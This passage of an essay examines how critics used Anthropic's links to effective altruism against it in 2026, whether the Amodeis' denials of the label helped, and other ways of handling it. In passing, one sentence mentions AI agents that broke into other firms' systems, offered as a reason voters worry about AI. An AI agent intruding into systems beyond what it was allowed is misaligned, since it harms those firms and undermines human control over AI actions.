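Without ties to effective altruism, Anthropic's critics would still have had many other ways to attack it. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One presented effective altruism as a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary.

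All of these lines of attack surged just after September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts got 173 million views. Because the attacks rose together, they suggest that the critics were worried about regulation and used whatever arguments they had. If the critics had mainly disliked effective altruism, that line of attack would probably have surged by itself. The second document against Amodei also fits this explanation, because it focused on his Democratic ties and left out effective altruism.

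This evidence is limited because Johnston writes for a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies and chose accounts that were already promoting the backlash. That sample can't show what critics in general think, and counting posts doesn't show which attacks worked.

Other labels might not have worked as well for Anthropic's critics. "Woke" and "Democrat" are insults only to people who dislike Democrats, but effective altruism also put off a Democratic donor and some of the left-wing critics who wouldn't side with Anthropic against Hegseth. It also let the adviser who wrote the White House memo fit rich donors, a marriage and a famous fraudster into one story, which would be hard to do with "regulatory capture". Without the EA label, Anthropic might have faced nearly as many attacks, but they would probably have been a little less effective.

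### Did disowning effective altruism help?

The Amodeis have tried to shed the label for years. In the 2025 Wired interview, Daniela Amodei rejected the terminology, said "I'm not the expert on effective altruism" and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Dario Amodei has insisted in several interviews, including one with Vanity Fair, that he isn't part of the movement. Askell denied that effective altruism was a theme of the organization but acknowledged that she had met effective altruists there.

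Some of the sharpest objections came from effective altruists. Critics on the movement's discussion boards argued that Daniela must know a great deal about effective altruism, since her husband co-founded two of its main institutions. They pointed out that Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and that several early investors and trustees came from the movement. They wanted Anthropic's leaders to say something like "yes, many people here are motivated by these ideas", but didn't demand that the company call itself an EA organization. They thought that evasiveness about facts anyone could look up would make Anthropic harder to trust on bigger questions.

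Others defended the Amodeis, and some thought it unfair to hold a couple's wedding website against an executive. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the quotes were misleading on their own, but sympathized with anyone facing a journalist who might search their old remarks for contradictions. The employee considered Anthropic much closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much further from it than actual EA organizations.

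The critics have the better argument, although they overstate it when they call the answers lies. People change their minds, and Daniela may well not have identified with effective altruism by 2025. But calling the term outdated, when several of her colleagues still used it to describe themselves, looks like an attempt to change the subject.

There is no sign that the denials reduced the political attacks. The adviser who wrote the September 2026 memo ignored them and put both Amodeis in the movement's network. Earlier denials hadn't stopped Sacks or Hegseth from bringing up effective altruism either. They probably couldn't have, because the label is based on friendships, donations and a marriage, and rejecting the word doesn't change those. The attacks might still have been worse if the Amodeis had embraced the movement, since the adviser could then have quoted them praising it.

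The denials don't seem to have hurt Anthropic much either, apart from the charge of evasiveness. Carlsmith left one of the movement's main funders to join Anthropic after the Wired interview, and EA charities still hope the founders will give them money.

### Ways to handle the label

A developer with ties like Anthropic's could embrace the label, and the best argument for doing so is that opponents can't expose what the company has already disclosed. The company could also describe the movement in its own words, and most people in the Rethink Priorities survey responded well to a friendly description. But a company can't control who else uses the name. If Anthropic had called itself effective altruist at its founding in 2021, it would have had to answer for Bankman-Fried in 2022 and OpenAI's board in 2023.

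Denying the label makes more sense if hardly anyone will check. Few Americans can explain what effective altruism is, so a short "no" may satisfy most customers, while a careful account of the founders' views would introduce the subject to people who had never thought about it. Denial is also honest for someone who doesn't share the movement's views. But the few people who do check are mostly journalists, rivals and political staff, and they can do the most damage. Evasiveness is especially risky for an AI safety company because it often has to ask the public to believe what it says about its own models.

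Altman and Hassabis argued for safety without the label in September. The best argument for this approach is that most voters already worry about AI, so a company can point to AI agents that broke into other firms' systems and not mention any philosophy. But dropping the label won't remove suspicion. Vance distrusted the whole industry's request for rules. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators thought that OpenAI, like Anthropic, seemed to be courting the public and trying to set the terms of its own oversight.

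Anthropic also can't avoid the subject as easily as a new company could. A reporter will eventually ask about Karnofsky, and Anthropic will have to acknowledge the ties or play them down. Briefly acknowledging them and then returning to the case for safety looks better than what it has done so far. Daniela could still have said that she didn't identify as an effective altruist, as long as she added that many of her colleagues did. That wouldn't have stopped the White House memo, but it would have left reporters less to expose.
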